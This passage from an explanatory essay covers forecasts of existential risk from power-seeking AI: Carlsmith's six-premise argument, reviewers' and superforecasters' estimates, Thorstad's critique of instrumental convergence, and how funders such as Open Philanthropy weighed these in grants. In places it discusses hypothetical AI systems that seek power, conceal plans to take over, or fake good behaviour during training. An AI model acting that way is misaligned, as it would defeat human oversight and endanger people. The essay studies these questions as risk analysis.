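The second premise is partly conceptual because whether a task needs planning depends on what counts as planning. The third rests on instrumental convergence. The fifth is vague about what it means for humanity to lose power. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed the report in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked whether it would cover a world run by computer emulations of human minds. Carlsmith replied that this depended on whether the emulations counted as human and on how far people had intended the change. The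 sixth premise depends on values because Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith based the first figure on his own forecast of AI progress. For the second, he expected planning to be useful for many jobs, but gave a 20% chance that people would mostly use collections of specialised tools instead. He was least sure about the third. Making a system that would never seek power in any situation looked very hard to him, but making one that behaved well in the situations it actually met might not be. He thought training against visible power-seeking might help a lot and tests would probably reveal many problems, but competition might lead people to use systems they knew to be risky.

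If the first three premises are true, people are tempted to use systems that are hard to make safe, so Carlsmith thought very costly failures were likely. He put the chance at only 65% because smaller failures would probably come first and serve as warnings. He saw a large gap between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and humanity losing control of the world. He admitted that he had not thought much about the last premise.

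Carlsmith asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

### Changing one premise at a time

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, and 12 made their reviews public. All but one of the reviews were available before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, gave his figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

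The table replaces one of Carlsmith's figures at a time with the reviewers' lowest or highest figure and keeps his other five. It leaves out one anonymous reviewer whose answers were ambiguous.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lowest reviewer | New total | Highest reviewer | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 10% (Wallace) | 0.8% | 90% (anonymous) | 7.1% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 20% (Thorstad) | 1.3% | 100% (Soares) | 6.4% |
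| 3. Hard to make safe | 40% | 0.1% (Thorstad) | 0.01% | 90% (Soares) | 11.6% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% (anonymous) | 0.8% | 95% (Soares, Wallace) | 7.5% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 0.5% (Thorstad) | 0.06% | 95% (Soares, Kokotajlo) | 12.2% |
| 6. A catastrophe | 95% | 50% (Aschenbrenner) | 2.7% | 100% (Soares) | 5.4% |

A very low figure for one premise makes the total negligible, but raising any one figure, even to 100%, cannot bring the total above 13% if the other five stay the same. Someone can therefore reject the conclusion by arguing that one premise is very unlikely, while anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely has to defend high figures for all six.

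In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no reasons and no new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell what changed his mind. He could have doubled his probability for the third premise or the fifth. He could also have raised each of the first five only slightly, by about a seventh, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, which gives 10%.

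### What the reviewers disputed

Among the reviewers, Soares gave the highest overall probability, more than 77%, and the philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, 0.00002%. The highest is nearly four million times the lowest. Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65%, the forecaster Eli Lifland 30% and Garfinkel 0.4%. The median was about 3%.

Most of the gap between Thorstad's and Carlsmith's estimates comes from two premises. Thorstad's figure for the difficulty of making systems safe is 400 times lower than Carlsmith's, and his figure for humanity losing power is 80 times lower. Together these make his total 32,000 times lower, and the other four premises lower it by only another factor of about seven. Soares, by contrast, gave a higher figure than Carlsmith for every premise.

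The reviewers with intermediate totals had different doubts. The philosopher David Wallace put the chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070 at only 10%. He suspected that anyone who learned how to build them would also learn a good deal about how their goals work. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought mistakes would be fairly easy to correct, and that even uncorrected systems might have values only slightly worse than ours, or better. One anonymous reviewer thought it 80% likely that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones, but expected early warnings to prevent a trillion-dollar failure. That reviewer and Wallace both reached a total of 2%, though they disagreed about almost every step of the argument.

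Garfinkel found the report clearer than almost everything else written on the subject. Its discussion of why people might use systems they knew to be unsafe changed his views most. He found its discussion of instrumental convergence least convincing.

### Thorstad's case against instrumental convergence

Thorstad had also asked in his review for a better argument for instrumental convergence, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) explains why he still thinks one is missing. He accepts that power would help agents achieve many of their goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that they will pursue it, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Carlsmith's argument needs an even stronger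 claim, that a wide range of AI systems would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

The usual argument for this claim is that developers will fail to give AI systems the goals they intend. Thorstad agrees that some failures are likely, but points out that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also count as a failure. A dangerous system would have to place far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight on another goal that it would disempower humanity to achieve it.

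Thorstad finds nothing close to that in the recorded examples, many of which involve very simple systems. In one, a simulated gardener rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Language models understand instructions much better than these systems. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds.

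That answer is good evidence that the model can recognise the moral problem, but weaker evidence about what a system would do while carrying out a long plan, since giving the right answer is different from acting on it. Thorstad also acknowledges that a system planning to take power would have good reason not to tell anyone.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues considered all the ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes. They proved that keeping options open is the better choice in at least as many of these shuffles as closing them off. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. The three states have different rewards, and a patient agent heads for the highest. In four of the six possible orderings,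 the highest reward is in the room, so the agent avoids shutdown.

Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and the room still has two, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 80% of the orderings. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever, and designers could remove the danger by telling them about Dreamland. One possible objection is that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. If so, we can infer little about what an agent wants from the number of states, and the argument about shutdown fails too.

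He adds that an agent acts on the rewards it actually has, not on a random shuffle of them. The theorem is also mainly about avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents would go on to gather resources at others' expense.

These objections show that the leading arguments don't prove the strong claim, but not that the claim is false. The lack of a proof can't by itself justify a figure as low as 0.1%. Such a figure makes more sense for someone who considers the claim very unlikely to begin with, and Thorstad does say that a strong claim needs a correspondingly strong argument. Also, Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some of the systems in use seek power, which could be true even if most don't.

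### The superforecasters' version

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's forecasting project, put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters. They first answered alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith reported their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

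| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's running total | Superforecasters' running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 40% | 58% | 20.8% | 41.8% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. A catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

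The product of the superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises was twice Carlsmith's. They thought it more likely than he did that people would want to build these systems and that safe ones would be much harder to build than unsafe ones. But they doubted that the systems would do enormous damage, and doubted even more that the damage would grow until humanity lost control. Replacing only their estimate for the fifth premise with Carlsmith's 40% would raise the product of all six from 0.2% to 1.7%.

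Their median for the overall probability was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Part of the difference may come from taking the median for each premise separately.

The forecasts also seem to have depended heavily on definitions. The superforecasters separately gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. The two definitions differ, so the answers don't contradict each other, but Carlsmith was not sure that the difference in wording justified such a large gap. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance that AGI, if it arrived by 2070, would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying this by 40% gives 2.4%, which is more than their 1% for 2070, although the later date allows another 130 years for a catastrophe to happen.

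### Do long chains make the total too low?

Soares thought Carlsmith's method had produced an estimate that was much too low. People like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they choose probabilities near the middle. If they give each step about 50%, the total is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Soares cites Nate Silver's 2% estimate for Trump's nomination as an example.

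The mistake is to estimate the chance of each step without fully assuming that the earlier steps have happened. In a simple example, there is a 50% chance that governments and companies are bad at handling new dangers. If they are, each of five steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if they aren't, each has a 10% chance. Judged separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five chances gives about 3%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30%. Once the first step has happened, governments and companies are probably bad at handling dangers, so the chance of the second step rises to 82%.

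Soares tested this on himself. He had multiplied his probabilities for three premises from a shorter version of the argument and got 77%. When he quickly put figures on all six, he got 69%, and he thought both results were too low. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. In both cases the six-premise calculation gave the lower answer, though this doesn't show which answer was better.

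A chain can also miss other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith agrees that this makes his estimate a lower bound. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or release one by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and doubts that they make up more than half of the danger from power-seeking AI.

Carlsmith tried to reduce the bias by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also rewrote the argument in positive terms, with a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares was unimpressed, because in that version humanity is safe if any one of the premises is false. Giving each of six ways to be safe a 50% chance would produce 98% safety just as automatically.

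Soares suggested writing survival as a chain of conditions too. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. If these had probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if one or more of the conditions failed. If it had a 20% chance of doing so, and were certain to survive when all three held, the total would rise to 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2, or 38%. This chain therefore has the same weakness, because it leaves out other routes to survival.

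Carlsmith's main defence is that some claims do need many things to be true. For instance, anyone estimating the chance that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should multiply. In comments on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued that leaving a claim whole can hide how many conditions it depends on. If a common cause links the steps, he would make that cause a separate premise. For example, he would first ask how well governments and companies handle dangers, then work out the risk separately for each answer.

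### Or does a vivid story make each step too believable?

The opposite worry is that a detailed story makes each of its steps seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group about a break in relations together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, even though two events can't be more likely together than either alone.

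Carlsmith shared some of this doubt. His argument seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

Multiplying probabilities gives some protection against a persuasive story, because you have to estimate the probability of each step, and the total can never exceed that of the least likely step. The superforecasters accepted the first three premises and still gave the fifth only 5%, so the story clearly didn't persuade them of every step. But multiplying can't correct estimates that are all slightly too high. If each of Carlsmith's six figures were a fifth too high, the correct total would be 1.7% instead of 5.1%.

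Comparing products with direct estimates doesn't show which bias is larger. Kokotajlo's overall estimate may be higher than his product because he conditioned badly when he gave the separate figures, or because the whole story was vivid to him when he judged it directly. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their direct estimates differed from their products. Their answers help identify such gaps but don't show which number is closer to the truth.

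### What the six premises achieved

The estimates for each premise show that more arguments about when AI will arrive, or how hard it is to make safe, would have done little to close the gap between the superforecasters and Carlsmith. The superforecasters needed a reason to think that people would fail to stop AI systems after the first serious damage, while Thorstad needed a reason to think that AI systems would want to take over at all. The totals alone would suggest that the superforecasters found every part of Carlsmith's argument a little less plausible than he did.

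Knowing this didn't bring the estimates together, much as in the adversarial collaboration. Carlsmith read the superforecasters' arguments but wasn't much persuaded by them. He was also unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. Still, he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view. He reasoned that higher estimates from them would have made him more confident, so lower ones had to make him less confident, though not by much if he would have expected low estimates anyway.

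Carlsmith was least willing to defer to them on the sixth premise, which he considers largely a question of ethics. Using his 95% there instead of their 40% would more than double the product of their six probabilities. Events could show whether AI systems cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, but not whether humanity losing power to those systems would be a catastrophe.

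## How funders turned disputed positions into grant decisions

Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed about how likely humanity was to lose power and how bad that would be. A funder has to take a position on both questions, because the expected value of a grant that reduces a risk is the reduction in probability multiplied by the value of what the catastrophe would destroy.

Suppose a $10 million grant cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation (0.000001 × 8 billion). If future people count just as much, and 10¹⁶ of them will live if humanity avoids extinction, it saves 10 billion. A sceptic might think the grant cuts the risk by only a thousandth as much.

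| Cut in the risk | Only the living count | 10¹⁶ future people count |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 lives, at $1,250 each | 10 billion lives, at a tenth of a cent each |
| One in a billion | 8 lives, at $1.25 million each | 10 million lives, at $1 each |

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has estimated that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. Donors who count only the living should prefer bed nets if the sceptic is right and the grant if the sceptic is wrong. Donors who count all 10¹⁶ future people should prefer the grant either way, even though the disputed probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand.

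Philosophers disagree about whether future people should count in this way, and no observation could settle the disagreement. On the total view, every happy life makes the world better, so a future without people would be an enormous loss. On the neutral view, making existing people happier is good, but creating more happy people is neither good nor bad. Other philosophers count future people but give their welfare less weight the later they live.

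### How large is the future?

The figure of 10¹⁶ future lives comes from Bostrom (2013), who assumed that a billion people would live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, each for a hundred years. He considered this conservative. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that every future life counts, but thinks calculations like Bostrom's are far too generous.

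All those people will live only if humanity survives another ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is r per century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. Even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Yet many people who want to spend money on reducing these risks estimate the risk this century at 15% to 20%. At a constant 20%, humanity would survive only four more centuries on average (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4).

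A grant made today is also unlikely to reduce the risk in the distant future. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, also from 2023, gives a formula for a grant that reduces the risk only in the present century. If v people live in each century and the risk of extinction is r in every century, cutting this century's probability of extinction by f saves f × v / r lives. The table applies this formula to the one-in-a-million grant, using Bostrom's figure of a billion people per century.

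| Constant risk per century | Expected future lives | Lives saved by the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 billion | 5,000 |
| 1% | about 100 billion | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 trillion | 1 million |

On this model, someone who thinks the world is very dangerous should value the grant less, because something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards. If the grant instead cut the risk by a fixed proportion, its value wouldn't depend on the level of risk, so halving the risk from 20% to 10% would be worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%. Either way, a high estimate of the total risk doesn't strengthen the case for reducing it, although people often use such estimates to argue for funding.

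Thorstad reworks a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie about spending $250 billion on protection against biological catastrophes. They assumed that this would cut the risk by 1% of its original level and that 10¹⁶ years of human life were at stake. With a starting risk of 2% per century, the programme would cost 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Adding a 20% risk per century from all causes raises the cost to $50, and also assuming that the programme reduces the risk only in this century raises it to $250. Thorstad puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100, so his changes take the programme from 800 times more cost-effective than those charities to 2.5 times less cost-effective.

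He also doubts that the population will stay near the number the Earth could support. In one projection, if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no extinction risk. The one-in-a-million grant would then save at most 30,000 future lives.

### The replies to Thorstad

The most common reply is that the risk may be high now but fall permanently if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% per century after that. The grant would then save 10 million lives, 2,000 times as many as with a constant risk of 20%. If the 20% risk lasted for 20 centuries instead of one, the grant would save only about 150,000. Thorstad recognises that this hypothesis could restore the enormous value of reducing the risk, but he thinks the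 evidence for it is poor.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. One reason to take this possibility seriously is that the arrival of superintelligent AI may be a danger that humanity passes through only once, whereas nuclear war remains possible for as long as the weapons exist. Another is that a well-behaved superintelligence might protect people from other threats.

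Even a 10% chance of reaching Bostrom's full 10¹⁶ people means that the grant saves a billion lives in expectation. That figure falls below the 8,000 living people the grant would save only if the chance of lasting safety is less than about one in a million. Thorstad's arguments make it easy to doubt that humanity will last a billion years, but a probability that low is much harder to justify.

Uncertainty about the rate of extinction has a similar effect. An economic review for the British government, led by Nicholas Stern, assumed a 0.1% risk per year, which gives humanity less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the rate should be at least ten times lower. At 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving that long is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally plausible should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18%. Averaging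 the rates first would give 0.4%.

Population forecasts are similarly uncertain. In comments on Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that groups with high birth rates would eventually make up more of the population, and that people might create vast numbers of digital minds. Thorstad answers the first point in his paper, noting that birth rates are falling even in the groups with the most children and that descendants don't reliably share their ancestors' enthusiasm for large families.

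In the same discussion, the economist Philip Trammell replied that donors can pay for better asteroid tracking, and that even a modest estimate of the future's value makes this better than the best global health charities. Other commenters objected that funders concerned about the long term mostly pay for work on AI, where it is much less clear which projects help. The asteroid example therefore supports giving some weight to the distant future, but does little to justify a particular AI grant.

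### Biological anchors

A funder of AI safety research also needs to know how soon the danger might arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a draft report that tried to estimate from biology when developers could afford to train transformative AI. This term means AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of 2020. No such system existed to measure, so she used several "anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, or that performed by all animal nervous systems over evolution. Other anchors assumed a neural network (the kind of program behind modern AI) about as powerful as a brain. These differed in their "horizon", Cotra's term for how long it takes to get feedback on whether the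 network has done well. She weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it.

She then estimated how fast computation would become affordable. She expected chips to get cheaper and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, and assumed that spending would then double every two years until it reached about 1% of US economic output.

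The table uses Cotra's weights in a much simpler version of her model. Each anchor has one round figure for the computation needed, chosen for illustration. A dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. Hardware prices halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the computation needed over the same period. Spending follows her path and levels off in 2042. In 2025, for example, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations, which achieve as much as 1.6 × 10²⁷ would with 2020 algorithms.

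| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Operations needed | Affordable by | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human childhood | 5% | 10²⁴ | before 2025 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon (up to minutes) | 20% | 10³⁰ | 2032 | 25% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10³³ | 2040 | 35% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon (up to days) | 30% | 10³⁴ | 2043 | 65% |
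| Brain-sized network, long horizon (up to years) | 15% | 10³⁷ | 2055 | 80% |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2072 | 90% |
| None of these | 10% | – | – | – |

The median is 2043, the year the running total passes 50%. Moving the 30% from the medium horizon to the short one brings the median forward to 2032, and moving it to the long one pushes the median back to 2055. This 23-year difference comes entirely from a judgement about how much practice an AI would need on long tasks, which nobody could measure in 2020. Cotra's own median was about 2050. She spread each anchor over many orders of magnitude, so changing her weights would move her median more smoothly.

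The assumption about algorithms matters just as much. In 2024 researchers associated with Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard of text prediction had halved about every eight months. Using that rate in the simplified model, with the weights unchanged, brings the median forward from 2043 to 2032. However, the abilities that would make AI transformative may not improve at the same rate as text prediction.

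The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the amount of computation used by a brain, or by evolution, is a poor guide to what an artificial system needs, because engineers may find a different way to build one. In 2022 Cotra revised her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate research would be transformative even if it couldn't match people at everything. Her 2020 forecast used many measured inputs but still depended heavily on a few subjective weights.

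Nick Beckstead, who ran the FTX Future Fund, also drew on Cotra's work for his view of how much computation AGI would need. He considered almost any amount plausible, from the computation done by one brain to a few orders of magnitude less than that done by evolution.

### The Future Fund's prize

The Future Fund gave away money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (September 2022) published the probabilities behind the fund's interest in AI and offered to pay anyone who persuaded the fund to change them. They wrote that better estimates could affect how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

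| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |

If the 15% also applies to AGI that arrives by 2043, the combined chance that AGI arrives by then and leads to a catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.15, or 3%. The lower thresholds for the $500,000 prizes would reduce this to 0.7%, and the upper ones would raise it to about 16%. The fund chose thresholds that required large changes in its estimates because such changes would have clearer consequences for its grants. It was therefore prepared for its combined estimate to be wrong by a factor of four or five in either direction.

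Beckstead called the numbers his own betting odds and said that other members of the team might disagree. He thought Carlsmith's estimates for the separate premises were reasonable, though the total was perhaps somewhat low. He spread the probability of AGI arriving over the whole century, making it about twice as likely in a given year now as in 2100. If the yearly probability declines in a straight line between those two levels and totals 60% by 2100, the probability before 2043 is roughly 20%, which matches his figure. He wrote that he was more confident in this shape than in any particular explanation for it.

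The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the three claims, or for the best critique of its position, even if the probabilities didn't change. Entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake, so a panel of superforecasters would review some entries and could recommend extra prizes.

The main prizes rewarded essays for changing estimates of how likely a catastrophe was, but not estimates of how much a grant could reduce that likelihood. A grant's expected value depends on both. An essay showing that safety research was useless would have left all three probabilities unchanged, though it should have changed the grants more than an essay that halved one of them.

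FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the contest's December deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, said it was very unlikely that anyone would receive a prize. He encouraged people who had started an essay to save it for a contest that Open Philanthropy was planning.

### What Open Philanthropy's contest rewarded

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller version of the competition, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. Entrants could write about the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for the first question and from about 5% to 50% for the second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.5% to 22.5%, so the funder had no single position for an essay to overturn. Two-thirds of the marks depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs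 and one-third on how well it clarified the concepts.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 entries. At least five of the six winners argued that AGI was further away or less dangerous than many people at Open Philanthropy believed. The judges didn't endorse everything in the essays, and some of them rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected.

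Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who shared the top prizes of $50,000 with Quintin Pope, argued from interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to die or to be much richer soon, so lenders would demand higher rates in either case. In a standard textbook model, a 30% growth rate would push interest rates above 30%, while a 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about five percentage points. Long-term rates in early 2023 were nowhere near that high, so investors apparently didn't expect AGI within 30 years. One weakness is that an investor who expects everyone to die can't earn much by waiting for market prices to reflect that belief.

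By analogy with human evolution, some researchers expect AI to become much more capable in a sudden jump and to abandon the goals its designers gave it. Pope argued that humans advanced quickly once culture let each generation build on what the last had learned. Before that, most of what individuals learned was lost when they died. Developers already train AI on accumulated human knowledge, so he saw no reason to expect the same jump.

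David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that AI systems are unlikely to fake good behaviour during training. To fake it, a system would need long-term goals of its own before it understood what its trainers wanted, and Wheaton thought it would normally learn the trainers' goals first. Zach Freitas-Groff, who won the same amount, looked for historical comparisons that could be used to set a starting probability. Michael Cohen won $25,000 for arguing that AI trained only to imitate people is probably safe.

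Alex Bates, who also won $25,000, wanted forecasters to account for their uncertainty about each step in an argument like Carlsmith's. If each of six steps is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, the average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 1.6% risk. But if three steps have a high chance and three a low one, the risk is only 0.07%. Most of the average comes from the few cases in which nearly every step is likely. This helps a funder decide which uncertainties to investigate, since research might reveal which case is real. But it is no reason to replace the 1.6% with 0.07% in the expected-value calculation, because the value of a grant depends on the average over all the cases.

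Open Philanthropy also awarded the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, calling its results the "best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The lowest estimate among Open Philanthropy's judges, about 5%, was well above the superforecasters' 1% for extinction if AGI arrived by 2070, though the judges' figure also covered other existential catastrophes. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.

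### Splitting the budget among worldviews

A funder that combines different worldviews into a single expected-value calculation may end up giving all its money to one cause. Open Philanthropy's answer was worldview diversification, which its co-founder Holden Karnofsky set out in 2016. Under this approach, the funder gives each worldview it finds plausible a share of the budget and looks for the best grants by that worldview's standards.

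Suppose a funder has $100 million and is equally confident in two worldviews. One counts only people alive today, and the other also counts 10¹⁶ future people. The funder can save a life for every $5,000 spent on bed nets, or spend the whole budget to cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. For simplicity, returns don't diminish, and bed nets have no effect on the distant future.

| How the funder spends the money | Lives saved if only the living count | Lives saved if future people count |
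|---|---|---|
| All on bed nets | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Half on each | 14,000 | 5 billion |
| All on extinction risk | 8,000 | 10 billion |

If the funder pools the worldviews, the bed nets are worth 20,000 lives and the extinction grants are worth about 5 billion (0.5 × 8,000 + 0.5 × 10 billion). The extinction grants would still be worth more if the funder had only a one in 100,000 credence in the second worldview. Under diversification, the funder splits the money equally, which saves 6,000 more living people than pooling does but gives up half the expected future lives.

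In a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra gave a rough estimate that Open Philanthropy's least effective long-term grants might cost about $200 trillion for each world they saved. That is $25,000 for each of 8 billion living people, which is less cost-effective than bed nets, but only two cents for each person if 10¹⁶ future people are counted.

Karnofsky gave practical reasons for diversification as well as moral ones. The best opportunities in any area run out as a funder spends more, and working in several areas builds expertise that may be useful if the funder changes its mind. He also imagined the worldviews as parties that agree to share the money before learning which of them has the most at stake. Diminishing returns alone can't justify an equal split in the example, because the extinction grants would have to become hundreds of thousands of times less effective before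 pooling favoured bed nets.

One objection is that the shares are arbitrary. A funder equally confident in the two worldviews might give each half the money, but it could also divide the first into a worldview that counts only humans and one that also counts animals. If each of the three received an equal share, the money for extinction risk would fall from half to a third, although nobody had learned anything new about extinction. Setting each share equal to the funder's credence in that worldview avoids this problem, but those credences are subjective.

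Fixed shares can also lead a funder into trades that contradict each other, as the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued in 2023. Suppose $5,000 always saves one human life, while the same amount spares 5,000 hens from cages this year but only 1,000 next year. A funder that moved $5,000 from its human budget to its animal budget this year, and moved $5,000 back next year, would save the same number of people and spare 4,000 more hens. A funder with separate budgets misses this gain unless someone compares the two areas and has some idea of next year's prices. Allowing such exchanges can preserve most of the benefits of diversification, but the funder must then make the comparisons between worldviews that separate budgets had let it avoid.

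In 2018 Karnofsky expected at least half of Open Philanthropy's money to go eventually to causes chosen for their effect on the long-term future. The judges of the 2023 essay contest included staff from both its Longtermism and Global Health and Wellbeing teams. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, still has separate programmes for causes such as AI, pandemics, global health and farm animals, and now runs them as funds that other donors can join. It therefore doesn't have to compare a malaria grant with an AI grant in a single calculation, but someone still has to decide how much money each area receives.

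### Did the forecasts change any grants?

The clearest documented effect is on research about forecasting and measurement. The Forecasting Research Institute says its tournament helped inspire Open Philanthropy's call for proposals to build better AI benchmarks, and the call cites the tournament. Concerned and sceptical participants had largely agreed that AI systems would reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. The institute has since done commissioned research for Coefficient Giving's grant decisions, but it keeps many details of its work with decision-makers confidential.

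There is much less public evidence about whether forecasts changed the amount spent on AI safety. Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016, when Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. Cotra's report came four years later, so it can't explain that decision, though it may have influenced the organisation's later spending. Schukraft's announcement of the contest winners doesn't give the judges' probabilities after they had read the essays, or name any grant that changed as a result. The Future Fund had said how large a change in probability would affect its spending, but it collapsed before it could act on such a change.

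## Risk from AI misuse: estimates whose parts can be tested

Misuse of AI is easier to study than whether AI systems would take power from humanity, which nobody can safely test. A person who wants AI's help to cause an epidemic or break into a company's network has to complete a series of tasks, and researchers can measure whether AI helps with harmless versions of some of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They first gave an overall estimate, then one under each of 13 assumptions about what language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do.

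| Supposition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop people from tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. By the experts' estimates, these would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The study didn't test any safeguards, so this figure is a forecast of how well they would work.

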